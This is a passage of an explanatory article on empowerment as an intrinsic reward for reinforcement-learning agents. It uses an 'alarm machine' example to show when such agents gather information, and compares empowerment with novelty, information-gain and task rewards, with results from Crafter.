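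On average, the loss is much smaller. In one part of their analysis, Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, and make each possible delay half as likely as the one before. After the agent has observed the alarm to be silent ten times, the probability that it will still ring is about 0.1%. The example is a strong objection if the agent's records must be reliable in every possible world, but a weaker one if they only need to be reliable on average.

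Some other rewards share this problem with empowerment. A count-based novelty bonus over at least 64 steps and discounted rewards for surprising observations lead the agent to skip inspection, because the active display keeps producing varied or unpredictable outputs. A discounted reward for information gained about the world does lead the agent to inspect.

### Optimal policies and learning agents

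The alarm result concerns policies that already maximise the reward, but an agent in training also tries other actions. If it began by choosing uniformly among the three starting actions (one for inspection and two for play), it would inspect in about a third of its first trials. If the alarm stayed the same between trials, the agent's training records would contain the answer, even if its final policy never inspected. Viteri and colleagues also note that an agent can gather evidence during training that it would not gather under its finished policy.

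Garg and colleagues studied a different question, because their exploration bonus faded out during training. The bonus improved results on some tasks, which is evidence that empowerment can usefully direct an agent's attention for a while. This is compatible with the alarm result.

### When control, information and task value agree

Adding a task to the alarm machine shows how the three differ. The agent should play if the task is to show a particular digit, but inspect if the task is to say at once whether the alarm will ever ring. An agent maximising empowerment would play in both cases, while one maximising a discounted reward for information about the world would inspect in both. Neither reward gives the agent any information about which task is coming.

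Empowerment and task value agree most closely when every skill reliably reaches its own outcome and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. If all outcomes also take the same time to reach, a state with more outcomes has both higher empowerment and a higher expected reward for the best choice, so the two measures rank states identically. The rankings can differ if skills are unreliable, outcomes differ only trivially, or rewards favour some states.

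Seeking empowerment encourages an agent to gather information when the unknown fact determines what its actions do. Suppose one of two buttons turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, but the agent doesn't know which is which. As with the hidden bit in the XOR world, the empowerment it calculates from its own beliefs is zero. Reading a label that identifies the buttons raises this to 1 bit, so the agent has a reason to read it. If a designer calculates empowerment from the true dynamics instead, it is 1 bit before and after, so reading the label doesn't increase the reward. In the alarm machine, even a calculation from the agent's beliefs would give no reason to inspect, because knowing about the alarm doesn't help the agent control anything.

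Information helps with a task when it would change what the agent should do. Learning whether the alarm will ring is useful if the agent has to decide whether to leave the building, but not if its only job is to display digits.

A designer can make empowerment more relevant to a task by choosing which outcomes count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues did this in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They measured the agent's influence only over its inventory, because an agent rewarded for controlling its health or hunger might learn to harm itself. Without any task reward, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier exploration method. Many of the achievements involve collecting or making items, so choosing the inventory already built in some knowledge of what would be useful in the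 game.
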